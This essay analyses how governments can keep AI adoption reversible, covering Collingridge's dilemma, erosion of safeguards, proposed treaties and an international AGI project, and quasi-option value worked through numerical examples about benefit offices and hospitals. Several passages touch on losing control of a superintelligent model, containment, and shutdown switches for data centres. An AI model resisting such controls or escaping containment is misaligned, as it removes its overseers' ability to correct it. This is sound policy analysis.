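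The data centre shows all four signs, but a commitment that is inflexible for the investor is not necessarily inflexible for the user. The owner can rent the same chips to many customers, so an agency can stop using AI without anyone having to close the building.

The four signs work less well for cumulative lock-in. Each of the ten offices could automate quickly, on a small scale and with little capital, so each would look flexible on Collingridge's list, even though undoing all ten costs 100. The same could happen with ten thousand chatbot subscriptions if staff stop learning to do the work themselves. An official who wants to catch this has to check the next purchase for the four signs and also estimate the control cost of all the steps together.

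Genus and Stirling also find in Collingridge's work a distinction between correcting errors and controlling a technology. An agency might fix faults in its AI benefits system every week while claimants, unions and parliament have no practical say in what the system is for. Collingridge thought trial and error needs interest groups that share power, each with a veto. But he did not explain how to decide who counts as affected, or how weaker groups would gain influence, so his answer does not resolve the concern about gradual disempowerment. Genus and Stirling also doubt that incremental change suits problems such as climate change, which call for large changes soon.

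### How societies have coped with the dilemma

Regulation has a better record than the dilemma might suggest. Edward Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, notes that industrial democracies have controlled many technological risks, often late. For example, they started cleaning up cars only after millions of dirty ones were on the road. This worked because regulators understood how the pollutants caused harm, even when the technology was new. Parson counts late control as a success only if nothing collapses or becomes irreversible in the meantime.

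Nuclear power and civil aviation are a different kind of success. Experts could not fully predict how such complex systems would fail, but a limited number of competent organisations ran them, and engineers could build in several layers of protection. Parson placed AI among the harder cases because the term covers so many activities that a rule can easily miss the ones it is meant to govern. AI now falls somewhere between those harder cases and nuclear power or aviation. A few companies train the most capable models, as a few operators run reactors, but many organisations decide separately what to use the models for.

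### Slow diffusion and resilience

"AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, makes an influential case for governing AI without drastic measures. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which brought great change, but over decades. The essay covers AI policy in general rather than lock-in, but its proposals for making correction possible are among the most developed.

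"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes inventing an AI method from building a product with it, getting people to adopt the product, and changing organisations and laws to make full use of it. Each stage takes time, however fast the methods improve. Electric generators did little for productivity for nearly 40 years because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines. Failures slow adoption further in high-stakes work. A sepsis detection tool from Epic, a health software company, did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

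If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will spread slowly, officials, like the agency that automated only one office every eight months, will have more time to notice harm. Slow diffusion is only a partial protection, though, because the changes that delay a technology's benefits can also make the technology hard to abandon. The factories took decades to redesign for electricity, and by then their owners could not have gone back to steam without redesigning them again.

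Narayanan and Kapoor are as sceptical of prediction as Collingridge was. They think estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because there is no record of similar events and no precise model to calculate from. Governments should therefore prefer policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong.

They also want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in its own right. Governments could fund research on how people actually misuse AI, require companies to report on use and failures, and tell researchers what kinds of evidence would affect policy. When choosing between policies, officials would consider what they would learn from each as well as its benefits and risks. Officials would then see harm sooner, which would help with the delay that makes the ten offices dangerous.

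Some of these safeguards already exist. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) describes record-keeping and incident reporting under the EU's AI Act, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology calls its AI risk framework a "living document". But revising a framework doesn't remove the systems that agencies installed under the previous version, so a government's use of AI can become steadily harder to change even if its rules stay easy to revise.

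Their main proposal is resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage when it does. They sort the measures into four groups:

- strengthening democracy more broadly, including a free press and fair labour markets;
- building the capacity to respond, for example through technical expertise in government and transparency rules for developers;
- measures that help whatever AI turns out to be like, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers;
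- measures that help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control, such as encouraging competition and the open release of models.

They recommend the last group only cautiously, and say that governments should be ready to change course. This advice is difficult to follow for open models, because a government can stop encouraging open releases, but a developer cannot take back copies that other people have already downloaded. By Collingridge's standard, each release therefore deserves more caution than the policy as a whole.

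Resilience also differs from reversibility. Suppose better complaint handling halves the harm per office from 6 units to 3, so that automating all ten offices causes 30 units of harm instead of 60. The agency is better off, but it is also locked in sooner. Full reversal now breaks even at the third office instead of the sixth, because it prevents less harm and costs as much as before. Keeping a supply of trained claims staff would lower the cost of reversal, so defenders of the safeguards reply need measures of that kind as well.

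### The exchange with Derek Thompson

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, published in May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson asked what would follow if the normal-technology view were wrong. Thompson (2026) praised the essay and accepted that the economic evidence so far fitted it. But he noted that cars changed the world without turning themselves into more dangerous machines, and he took seriously the possibility that AI systems will start building better AI systems, and so acquire dangerous abilities faster than laws can respond.

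Narayanan and Kapoor answered in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They conceded that their argument about slow diffusion does not cover misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adapt. For misuse, their case depends on whether defenders can keep up. When computer worms began to spread across the internet, causing billions of dollars in damage, software makers improved their products, tested them automatically and paid people to report flaws, and governments did not restrict access to computers.

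They contrasted this with "extraordinary" intervention, which they define by three features. It acts on harms that people expect but have not yet seen, it restricts people who are not directly responsible for them, and it bypasses the normal process of making law. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification must be. (They also think that limiting who can obtain powerful AI would need ever stricter controls to keep working.)

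In one of their examples, the US government restricted the export of encryption software and proposed giving itself a way into private communications. Court rulings and executive decisions later reversed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. By contrast, they say, attacks with dynamite helped to expand government surveillance, and the public accepted it. Two cases are too few to show which outcome is more common.

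Narayanan and Kapoor's most important concession is that governments' record on resilience is "underwhelming". They say the US federal government has taken no concrete action even on measures that both sides of the AI debate support, such as transparency and auditing. They blame a system in which many bodies can block a decision and procedures keep multiplying. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, while a restriction on AI companies may need only an order from the president.

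This weakens their argument as a forecast more than as a recommendation. Their argument shows that governments could do much more to preserve their ability to correct mistakes, but gives little reason to expect that they will. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, an earlier companion piece, Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself in the way that worries Thompson.

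### Incrementalism that counts reversal cost

The central argument of the safeguards reply does not depend on whether AI is a normal technology. If officials ask how much harder each step makes it to undo everything done so far, the conclusion of the self-defeat argument no longer follows.

In the ten-office example, the agency could set a rule before it knows of any harm. It guesses that automation might do up to 6 units of harm per office, and it expands only while full reversal would prevent more harm than it costs. At the costs given earlier, it stops at five offices until it finds a way to lower the reversal cost or learns enough to lower its guess. If harm of that size then appears, full reversal will still be worth its cost.

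This rule also helps with the thresholds that worried Goodin and Waldner. The agency doesn't need a theory that predicts where a threshold lies, because it has limited its exposure to any harm of up to 6 units per office, whatever the cause. This protection could still fail if the agency's guess of 6 units was too low.

Such an agency still works incrementally in most respects. It has to make one comparison that Lindblom's method does not require, between the current service and the service before automation, but this is far less work than ranking every value and every policy. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) similarly recommends designing AI policy measures from the start so that they can be revised and rolled back.

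So the self-defeat argument refutes incrementalism that ignores how difficult or expensive each step would be to reverse. It doesn't settle whether officials can take this into account in practice. They may estimate it badly or have reasons not to look into it. They may also estimate it correctly and proceed anyway, because the savings come this year and their successors will have to deal with the lock-in.

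### Safeguards can wear away too

Critics can turn the self-defeat argument against the safeguards. A safeguard also depends on many small decisions, which officials make under the same pressure to save money and keep up with competitors. Suppose the agency keeps 100 trained claims staff in reserve and would need 60 of them to run the service by hand. Each year it leaves ten vacancies unfilled. Claimants notice nothing, and each saving is easy to defend. After four years the reserve is just large enough, and after five it is too small, even though nobody decided to abolish the safeguard.

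In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) describe how this happens inside organisations. Deviance becomes normal when people break a safety norm, nothing goes wrong, and they gradually come to accept the breach. They identify four causes: pressure to produce, false confidence from past success, organisational divisions that keep warnings from people who could act on them, and regulators who grow too close to the firms they oversee.

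The term comes from research on the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Engineers had seen erosion in the rubber seals of the booster rockets on earlier flights, but each safe return made the next flight easier to approve. Eventually, engineers who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that it was unsafe, when managers should have had to show that it was safe.

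A minor piece of flight software on Boeing's 737 MAX gained more authority during development and came to rely on a single sensor. Boeing assessed each change as acceptable. Its own employees did much of the certification work for the aviation regulator, whose managers overruled some of their own engineers. The software then contributed to two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019. Parson had earlier used civil aviation as a model of built-in precaution, so even strong safeguards can weaken after decades of success.

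Barkett and colleagues see the same causes in AI companies, which write, carry out and enforce most of their own safety policies. Competition adds to the problem. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) observes that if one company cuts its safety testing, others come under pressure to do the same. Collingridge had already listed competition among the obstacles to control, because rivals tend to race along one path and stop examining others.

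The evidence for erosion shows how drift works, but not how often it ends in failure. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which comes from their choice of well-documented disasters. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found similar drift in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. Drift therefore seems common, but many organisations may notice it and recover without becoming a case study.

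Recent events at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, support both sides. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that chief executive Dario Amodei said the company held back its Mythos model for four months. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep pace. If safeguards could only weaken under competition, we would not expect a leading company to do this.

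However, a company can end a pause it imposes on itself. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back, and he proposes principles for legislation. But companies can also shape the law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that safety advocates thought Anthropic's bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that the company said it would revise the bill.

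Voluntary commitments can at least leave a public record. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives goals that the company has completed or substantially changed. One goal, on testing its defences against misuse, was due in January 2027, and the company reported completing it in October 2026. Outsiders can compare the old goals with the new ones, but the company still decides what the goals are.

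### What defenders of safeguards have to show

Defenders of incremental governance only have to show that a safeguard lasts long enough for people to notice harm and respond to it. The reserve of claims staff, for example, is sufficient if the agency discovers the harm and acts within four years, even though the reserve would have been too small in the fifth. This also answers the worry that every safeguard needs another to protect it, and so on without end, because slowing a safeguard's decline may be enough.

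They also have to show that somebody would notice the decline. A vote to repeal a law is public, but unfilled vacancies may attract no attention. The agency could test the reserve by running one office without AI for a week each year and publishing how many claims the staff decided. Tran's review suggests that such evidence is scarce. The national AI indicators it examines cover resources such as investment and skills, but mostly don't measure whether institutions correct mistakes or have a workable way out.

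Finally, the people who maintain the safeguard need protection from pressure to cut it. Barkett and colleagues recommend safety teams that can delay a release without being overruled by the managers who want to ship it. They also recommend outside evaluators who do not depend on the companies for money or access, modeled on the independent board that investigates American air accidents. Tran argues that evidence of a mistake has to reach a body that can order a correction while a feasible alternative still exists.

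For the claims staff, a legislature could set the minimum size of the reserve by law, fund it from a separate budget and have an outside inspector run the annual test. A manager could then no longer save money by leaving vacancies open. But these protections would also make the reserve harder to cut if the legislature had set the minimum too high or AI made the reserve unnecessary.

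## The case for making good rules binding early

Even if incremental governance can defeat itself, another approach would not necessarily work better. Some critics propose that lawmakers use path dependence deliberately, by finding rules they have good reason to trust and making them hard to reverse before bad arrangements take hold.

### Lock-in as a tool

The most developed version of this idea comes from climate policy. Levin, Cashore and colleagues (2012), in *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems*, call climate change "super wicked" because time is running out, the people trying to solve it also cause it, no central authority can impose a solution, and governments keep postponing costs that they know they should accept now. They compare such governments, which need ways to bind their future selves, to a smoker trying to quit who pays someone on Monday to hide her cigarettes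 on Thursday because she doesn't trust herself to resist them by then.

Levin and colleagues think sweeping laws usually fail, because a law that makes everyone change at once rarely wins enough support, and if it does pass, the shock can turn people against it. They instead recommend "progressive incrementalism", in which small measures build on each other. For each measure, they say policymakers should ask what would immediately make it hard to reverse, what would strengthen its support over time, and what would bring in new supporters without driving away the old ones. Making a measure hard to reverse gives policymakers more time, but solving the problem requires support that strengthens and spreads. The International Public Policy Association describes Cashore's aim as finding policy levers that are "easy to pull" but "hard to reverse".

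One example from Levin and colleagues is the carbon tax that British Columbia passed in 2008, starting at 10 dollars a tonne and rising by 5 dollars each year. The province won over business by matching the tax with cuts to other taxes. It also shared revenue with municipalities and school boards that had promised to become carbon neutral, and they would lose money if a later government scrapped the tax. The tax was only four years old when Levin and colleagues wrote, so the example shows how to build support for a rule but not how long the rule will last.

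Most of the evidence Levin and colleagues give that small measures can last comes from unintended effects. For example, the US government bought light water reactors for its navy, and the contracts and training gave that design a head start in civilian power. By the mid-1980s, light water reactors supplied over 80 per cent of the country's nuclear capacity. Levin and colleagues want policymakers to create such effects deliberately, but they admit that path dependence is as likely to worsen the problems they address as to solve them.

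The arithmetic of the ten offices also applies to a good rule. Suppose the offices adopt, one by one, a rule that a person must review every refused claim. Scrapping the rule would save 6 units per office, but jobs and procedures come to depend on it, so scrapping it in *k* offices costs *k*². With five offices, a minister could save 30 units at a cost of 25. With seven, scrapping the rule would save 42 units but cost 49, so the rule is safe. The same kind of reversal cost that trapped the agency in a harmful system now protects claimants, though it would protect a bad rule equally well.

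Incrementalists can therefore use lock-in too, but they give up part of Lindblom's method when they do. They still take small steps, but they can no longer quickly fix a rule that turns out to be a mistake. They also need a goal. Levin and colleagues could take theirs from climate science, which gives a rough idea of how far emissions have to fall. AI policy has no such target, and Narayanan and Kapoor, in their first essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, think experts are unlikely ever to agree about AI risk. Lock-in may suit transparency rules, which both sides of the AI debate support, better than limits on what AI can do.

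The supporters who make a rule last can also keep it weak. BP and Shell backed emissions trading, whose rules they helped shape, but lobbied against European fuel standards that would have penalised oil from Canada's oil sands. An AI company might similarly welcome a reporting law it already obeys and fight anything stricter. Governments can also back the wrong technology. California's early subsidies for wind power paid for cheap turbines that worked badly, which helped give renewable energy a reputation for unreliability.

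### Licences and nonproliferation

Proposals for governing the most capable AI are usually more drastic. Narayanan and Kapoor use the term "nonproliferation" for policies that limit how many people or organisations can obtain powerful AI. These include export controls on chips, licences to build or distribute advanced models, and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

A licensing law would determine who may develop advanced AI, giving power to the regulator and the companies it approved. It could be harder to undo than it looks. A legislature could repeal the law or the regulator could grant more licences, but the approved companies would have good reason to defend a law that kept out competitors. After some years, few people outside those companies might know how to build such models or have enough access to study their safety.

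Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to every kind of licence. They credit the threat of losing a licence with keeping self-driving car companies careful, and think Cruise fell behind its rival Waymo in large part because it lost one. A regulator deciding whether to revoke such a licence can look at what the cars have done on the road, but it has to decide whether to license the training of a new model before anyone has used the model.

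### Treaties to halt or slow AI

Because one country's licensing law doesn't bind another's developers, most proposals for strict limits rely on treaties. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a 2025 review, reports that some people prefer treaties between two states, which they consider more feasible in the short term.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted one of the strictest treaties in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². It would also ban research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train. Anyone with more than 16 top-end chips (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

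The United States and China would hold most of the power as the initial members of the treaty's Executive Council. The council can amend the treaty only by consensus, so either country could block any loosening of its main terms. The treaty has no end date, although Scher and colleagues expect governments to lift the restrictions once researchers have a long record of solving alignment problems. A country could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters or disable them permanently. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could respond with sabotage or military strikes.

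Scher and colleagues' argument for acting early is itself about path dependence. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, which is too few to require approval. Chips will also spread in the meantime. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, governments will have to control how people run it as well as who trains the next one. If this argument is right, a government that waits for more evidence may no longer be able to enforce the rule it wants.

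Such a treaty also needs a way to end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment. None of them specifies what would show that the treaty had done its job and could lapse, and they mostly cover how a dissatisfied country can leave.

Finke recommends a five-year limit on training while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. If governments can't agree on those conditions, they can extend the limit by two years or let it end. A country could leave at four months' notice, because that is about the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre. Members also need to be able to respond if an outsider starts to catch up.

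If governments cannot agree, Scher and colleagues' halt continues, while Finke's limit ends. Finke's plan therefore makes a halt easier to end, whether or not it is mistaken. AI companies that expect the limit to lapse could spend the five years preparing to expand. Treaties of unlimited duration can also fail, as when the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

A looser agreement would be easier to undo. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill discusses ways to slow an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research and capabilities rise very quickly. For instance, the United States and China could each promise to limit how many power stations they build a year, as long as the other does the same. Each government would keep its own authority and could end the arrangement by building more. Power stations are easy to see, so cheating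 would be hard to hide. But MacAskill also thinks improvements in software alone might bring massive gains, and a limit on construction would do little to stop those.

### One international project

MacAskill's more ambitious plan is for several governments to develop AGI together. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, which would give the project a monopoly for at least a short time.

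The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as whether to release a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders, so the United States could block them but not take them alone. To guard against an American takeover, leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut down the project's data centres.

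The treaty would be temporary, an idea MacAskill takes from the satellite organisation Intelsat. Members would have to agree a permanent arrangement within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. That deadline may be too late. MacAskill argues that whoever controls superintelligence could become something like a world government. If that happened within the five years, the other members would be renegotiating with a project they could no longer resist. The shutdown switches might protect them better than the deadline, if the switches still worked.

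The plan would also speed up AI. MacAskill suggests funding training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be, so that the project gets far enough ahead to slow down at dangerous moments. He says he would accept earlier AGI in exchange for that control. He offers the proposal tentatively, and concentration of power is one of his main worries about it.

### Erosion, single points of failure and state power

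Narayanan and Kapoor think controls on access to AI would constantly erode. In their second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that a nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium, which is very hard to obtain, while the methods for building AI are widely known and rivals can catch up within months. Scher and colleagues reply in effect that advanced chips are a bottleneck too, since frontier training takes thousands of them and few companies can make them. But they agree about the erosion, and their threefold annual fall measures it. They propose banning the research that causes it, the kind of escalation Narayanan and Kapoor warn against.

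Controls can also become a single point of failure. If a government relies on keeping powerful models in a few hands, one leak or one cheaper training method can defeat the whole policy. When many products use the same few models, one flaw can affect many of them, as when worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A government could reduce this danger by strengthening its other defences at the same time, but Narayanan and Kapoor worry that controls draw attention away from that work.

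They also expect the state's new powers to grow, because AI will not be the last technology with both peaceful and harmful uses, and each new one would bring calls for similar restrictions. But one of their examples is more encouraging than they suggest. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, a US senator proposed making it a crime to distribute bomb-making information online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. Ordinary lawmaking narrowed the rule before it became binding, so the example is a reason to be wary of emergency powers, but not of binding laws in general.

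Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse a system that tracks chips and researchers, but argue that the present course is worse because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. On this view, temporarily concentrating control is less harmful than an outcome nobody can undo. This argument holds only if the concentration is temporary, and their treaty has no end date.

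Narayanan and Kapoor concede in return that nonproliferation might help contain a superintelligence. The wider access they favour could make containment harder, so each side's preferred policy could do serious harm if the other side is right about AI.

### A bad rule or a bad pattern of use

The dispute depends on whether the risk of being stuck with a bad law is greater than the risk of being stuck with the harm the law is meant to prevent. Suppose a parliament is considering a law, very hard to repeal, that makes all ten of an agency's offices keep people in charge of benefit decisions. There is a 30 per cent chance that the law will turn out to be a mistake, and being stuck with it would do 20 units of harm, so its expected harm is 6 units. Without the law, there is a 25 per cent chance that the agency locks in harmful automation, which would do 60 units of harm. The law would cut that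 chance to 5 per cent, reducing expected harm by 12 units. That is more than the 6 units expected from the law itself, so parliament should pass it.

Suppose that a reserve of trained staff, at little cost, would cut the chance of harmful lock-in from 25 to 10 per cent without any such law. Adding the law would reduce it by only another 5 points, a benefit worth 3. The law's expected cost is 6, so parliament should rely on the reserve. The case for binding rules therefore depends on how much they add to what reversible safeguards already achieve.

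Waiting would also change the figures. Parliament might learn whether the law is a mistake. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open for such learning quasi-option value. Meanwhile, each office that automates would make harmful lock-in more likely.

Nobody has reliable figures of this kind for advanced AI. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is unacceptable, and a loss that large outweighs almost any temporary harm from a bad rule. But a bad rule might also do permanent damage, for example by leaving one government or project in charge of everyone else. Because irreversible disaster is possible either way, the comparison depends much more on how likely each disaster is, and Narayanan and Kapoor distrust estimates of that kind.

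## What it is worth to keep a choice reversible

A parliament or agency deciding whether to act now or wait needs to know how much the ability to change its mind is worth. In the 1970s, economists worked out how to calculate this for decisions about building on wild land.

### Quasi-option value

Suppose a government can develop a valley now or later and cannot restore it afterwards. It doesn't yet know how much people will come to value the valley in its wild state. A conventional appraisal averages the possible future values and approves the project if the benefits exceed the costs. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that this favours building too early, because it ignores that the government can act on what it later learns about the valley's value only if it hasn't already built. They called the value of keeping that choice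 open quasi-option value. Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year.

A hospital is deciding whether to let an AI system sort its referrals over two periods. A good system is worth 10 per period and a bad one is worth −20. There is a 30 per cent chance that the system is bad, and the hospital learns which kind it is after the first period. On average, using the system is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20, or 1 per period.

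If the hospital could never remove the system, adopting it now would be worth 2. The hospital could instead wait and learn whether the system is good without using it, for example from a trial abroad. It would then gain nothing in the first period and adopt in the second only if the system is good. This makes waiting worth 0.7 × 10, or 7, which is clearly better than adopting now.

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines quasi-option value as the value of postponing when you expect to learn, minus the value of postponing when you don't. A hospital that waited and learned nothing would adopt in the second period for an average gain of 1, so the quasi-option value is 7 − 1, or 6. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, subtract it from the value of adopting early. An official who overlooks learning compares 2 for adopting now with 1 for adopting later, and adopts. Subtracting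 6 turns the 2 into −4, and the official waits. Fisher and Hanemann stress that this only corrects a calculation that left out learning. An official who has already compared 2 with 7 should not count the 6 again, because the 7 includes it.

Irreversible steps can still be right. If the chance of a bad system were 10 per cent, permanent adoption would be worth 14 and waiting only 9. The two would be equally valuable at 20 per cent. The prospect of learning also does not always favour caution. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, it does so more widely than economists had recognised, but not when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

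Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied a related idea to business investment in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*, comparing an investment opportunity to a financial option, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a set price. Pindyck's earlier paper *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 now, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability. At 10 per cent interest, building now is worth $300, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386.

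Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that quasi-option value and Dixit and Pindyck's option value are equivalent. Traeger shows that they differ. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the value of the best plan when waiting is possible minus the value of the best choice between now and never. For the hospital, that is 7 − 2, or 5. Both measures favor waiting, but the hospital gains 5 by waiting rather than adopting now, so an analyst who reported the quasi-option value of 6 as that gain would overstate it.

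### Adopting with a way out

A hospital can usually remove an AI system if it pays enough. Let *c* be the cost of removing it. The hospital gains 1 on average in the first period. In the second, it keeps a good system or pays *c* to remove a bad one, for an average gain of 7 − 0.3*c*.

| Plan | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt for good | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wait and learn without use | 0 | 7 | 7 |
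| Wait and learn nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Adopt, and leave if the system is bad | 1 | 7 − 0.3*c* | 8 − 0.3*c* |

Adopting with a right to leave is better than waiting only if *c* is below about 3.3, but it is better than permanent adoption as long as *c* is below 20. Above 20, the hospital would rather put up with another period of harm than leave, so the right to leave is worth nothing.

This lets us put a value on Collingridge's advice to keep control costs low. Each unit cut from the reversal cost is worth 0.3, because the hospital has a 30 per cent chance of paying it. A safeguard that cut the cost from 20 to 2 would be worth 5.4, or 1.8 if the chance of a bad system were only 10 per cent. People who agree about how a safeguard works may therefore disagree about whether to pay for it, because they have different estimates of how likely harm is.

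Safeguards also encourage adoption. Abel, Dixit and colleagues (1996), in *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment*, found that firms have more reason to invest if they can later sell what they bought. Similarly, the hospital waits when *c* is 20 but adopts when *c* is 2, because adopting is then worth 7.4 and waiting is worth 7. If the safeguard has decayed by the time the hospital needs it, and the cost is back at 20, the hospital would have been better off with no safeguard, because it would have waited and had a plan worth 7 instead of 2.

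### Learning from use

Waiting was worth 7 only because the hospital could learn without using the system. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning and contrast it with dependent learning, where the action itself produces the information. For example, an oil company may have to drill off the California coast to find out whether there is enough oil. But biologists can study the medicinal uses of a valley's plants without anyone building in it, and Fisher and Hanemann thought most environmental cases involved independent learning.

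If the hospital can learn only by using the system, waiting is worth 1, less than even permanent adoption. A hospital that adopts and can leave for less than 20 does better than both. So incrementalists have a good case if and only if use teaches something that tests do not and leaving is still easy when people learn it. Critics can accept that people learn from use and still object that reversal becomes harder, without anyone noticing, while they are learning.

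The value of a pilot depends on how much use it takes to reveal a fault. Suppose the hospital tries the system in a tenth of its clinics and can never undo that adoption. If the trial is enough to show whether the system is bad, the plan is worth 6.5, nearly as much as waiting for somebody else's trial. But if it gives only a one-in-ten chance of noticing a bad system, the plan is worth about 1.6, less than adopting everywhere. The best choice in that case is to adopt in about 58 per cent of clinics, which is worth about 3. Small pilots are therefore most useful for faults that show up in a few cases, and much less useful for faults that appear only at scale, as with the thresholds that worried Goodin and Waldner.

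### Reversal costs that depend on other adopters

Suppose ten hospitals share a pool of nurses who can sort referrals by hand. As with the ten benefit offices, reversal gets harder as more hospitals automate. Let each hospital's reversal cost be twice the number of hospitals that have adopted the system, so it is 2 if only one has and 20 if all ten have. The system is either good for all ten hospitals or bad for all ten.

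A hospital that considers only its own decision estimates its reversal cost at 2, values adopting at 7.4 and waiting at 7, and so adopts. Ten such appraisals add up to 74. But once all ten hospitals have adopted, each faces a reversal cost of 20 and has a plan worth 2, for a total of 20. If all ten had waited and learned from a trial elsewhere, the total would have been 70. The best plan is for one hospital to adopt while nine wait, which is worth 70.4.

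In this case an accurate forecast of the reversal cost would have prevented the mistake, because the second hospital would have waited if it had known its cost would be 4. Sometimes a forecast is not enough. Suppose each hospital can learn only from its own use, so that waiting is worth 1. The hospitals do best as a group if six adopt, for a total of 30.4. But a seventh hospital adopts even if it knows all the costs, because it gets 3.8 from adopting and only 1 from waiting. The others follow for the same reason until all ten have adopted and the total has fallen to 20. Each hospital counts its own reversal cost correctly but ignores the 2 it adds to every other hospital's.

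*Expandability, Reversibility, and Optimal Capacity Choice* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1997) models a firm whose cost of shedding capacity varies with how much it has installed. The firm pays all of that cost itself, so it has good reason to take it into account. With separate hospitals, a health ministry would need to limit the number of adopters or charge each one for the cost it imposes on the rest.

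### Economic models of AI adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that grows faster than the old one but may turn out to be very harmful. If disaster strikes, some sectors cannot switch back to the old technology. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, so society should adopt the new technology slowly at first and then speed up.

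In the numerical example, the technology initially has a 20 per cent chance of being disastrous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is disastrous has fallen to about 8 per cent. Half of the sectors using the technology when disaster strikes cannot stop using it, and the damage is one to five times what they produce. If the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year and the old one by 2 per cent, full adoption should take about 40 years.

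Oddly, if the new technology grows by 3.8 per cent a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. As the technology becomes more capable, its misuse does more damage. At the 4 per cent discount rate that Acemoglu and Lensman use, permanent damage that starts at 1 a year is worth about 71 today if it grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and 500 if it grows by 3.8 per cent. The result therefore depends heavily on the growth rate being just below the discount rate, and the 60 years should not be read as a forecast or a timetable.

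Companies adopt faster than this because they bear only part of the harm. If the hospital in the earlier example counted only half the damage from a bad system, it would value permanent adoption at 8 and waiting at 7. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax set separately for each sector could correct this. If regulators can't set such taxes, they could at least keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

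Their model assumes that society learns only as time passes, no matter how many sectors have adopted, and that whether one sector gets stuck is independent of whether others do. It therefore includes irreversible steps but no lock-in that builds up across them. If each adopter made it harder for the others to leave, there would be a further reason to go slowly, and the tax would have to account for that effect too.

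The economist Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replaced the first assumption. In his two-period model, the chance of noticing a harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI. (Applying this assumption to the hospital's clinics gives the 58 per cent above.) He then asked whether the prospect of learning makes early adoption more or less attractive. An optimist here is someone who already expects AI to do more good than harm.

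| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from use | More attractive | Less attractive to an optimist, often more attractive to a pessimist |
| Learning in the lab | No difference | Less attractive to an optimist, no difference to a pessimist |

When adoption is reversible, even a pessimist may want to adopt to learn. If the hospital had a 40 per cent chance of getting a bad system, it would lose 2 on average in the first period but, with free reversal, gain 6 in the second, so the experiment would be worth 4. Gans recommended small-scale experiments over a pause in a 2024 column, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, while it is still possible to limit the damage.

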